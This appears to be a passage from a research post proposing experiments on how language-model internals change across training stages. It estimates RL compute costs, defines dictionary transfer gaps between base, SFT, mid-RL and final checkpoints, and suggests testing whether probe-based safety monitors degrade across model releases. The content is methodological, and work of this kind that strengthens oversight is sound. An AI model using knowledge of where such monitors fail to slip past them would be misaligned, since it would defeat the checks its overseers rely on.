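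Most outside groups lack the compute for long reinforcement learning on large models. The extra 1,550 steps for OLMo 3.1 32B took about 113,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 730,000 GPU-hours, or 70% of the amount used to train the base model. The 1B recipe can't replace such a run, because it limits answers to 2,048 tokens and reasoning models often write far more. A university group could therefore settle what happens under SFT and distillation in small models, but would get only a first indication for RLVR.

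### What only a frontier laboratory can do

A laboratory could answer the question for its own model without releasing weights, data or features. It would take four versions of one model (the base model, the model after SFT, one from midway through reinforcement learning, and the final one), train a dictionary on each, and apply every dictionary to every version. If $U_j(D_i)$ is the unexplained variance when the dictionary from version $i$ rebuilds the activations of version $j$, the transfer gaps are

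$$G_{ij} = U_j(D_i) - U_j(D_j)$$

Comparing the four versions gives twelve gaps. A large gap between the base model and the SFT model, followed by small ones, would show that the pattern in open checkpoints from each training stage also holds for frontier models. A large gap between the midpoint of reinforcement learning and the final model would show that heavy reinforcement learning keeps changing the internals. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshots already covers some of these gaps, but it omits the base model and doesn't give the figures.

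The laboratory would also have to report how much training separates the versions, at least as a share of pretraining compute. This is probably the number it would least like to publish, but ratios between the stages would be enough to tell whether the internal changes level off or keep growing with more training.

Nobody trains a frontier model twice to estimate noise, so uncertainty would have to be estimated from dictionaries trained with different seeds and from smaller internal runs. The continued-pretraining control needs no extra training run, because laboratories already keep checkpoints from late in pretraining. The difference between two of these checkpoints shows how much ordinary training changes the model over a known number of tokens. To guard against selective reporting, the laboratory should choose the layers, test text and model versions before it sees any results, or let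 an outside evaluator choose them.

Monitors already in use would provide evidence with less work. A developer that retrains a probe-based monitor for each new model could first run the old monitor unchanged on the new model, then publish both monitors' scores and the seed-to-seed variation. Over several releases, these results would show outsiders how quickly such monitors degrade on the models people use.
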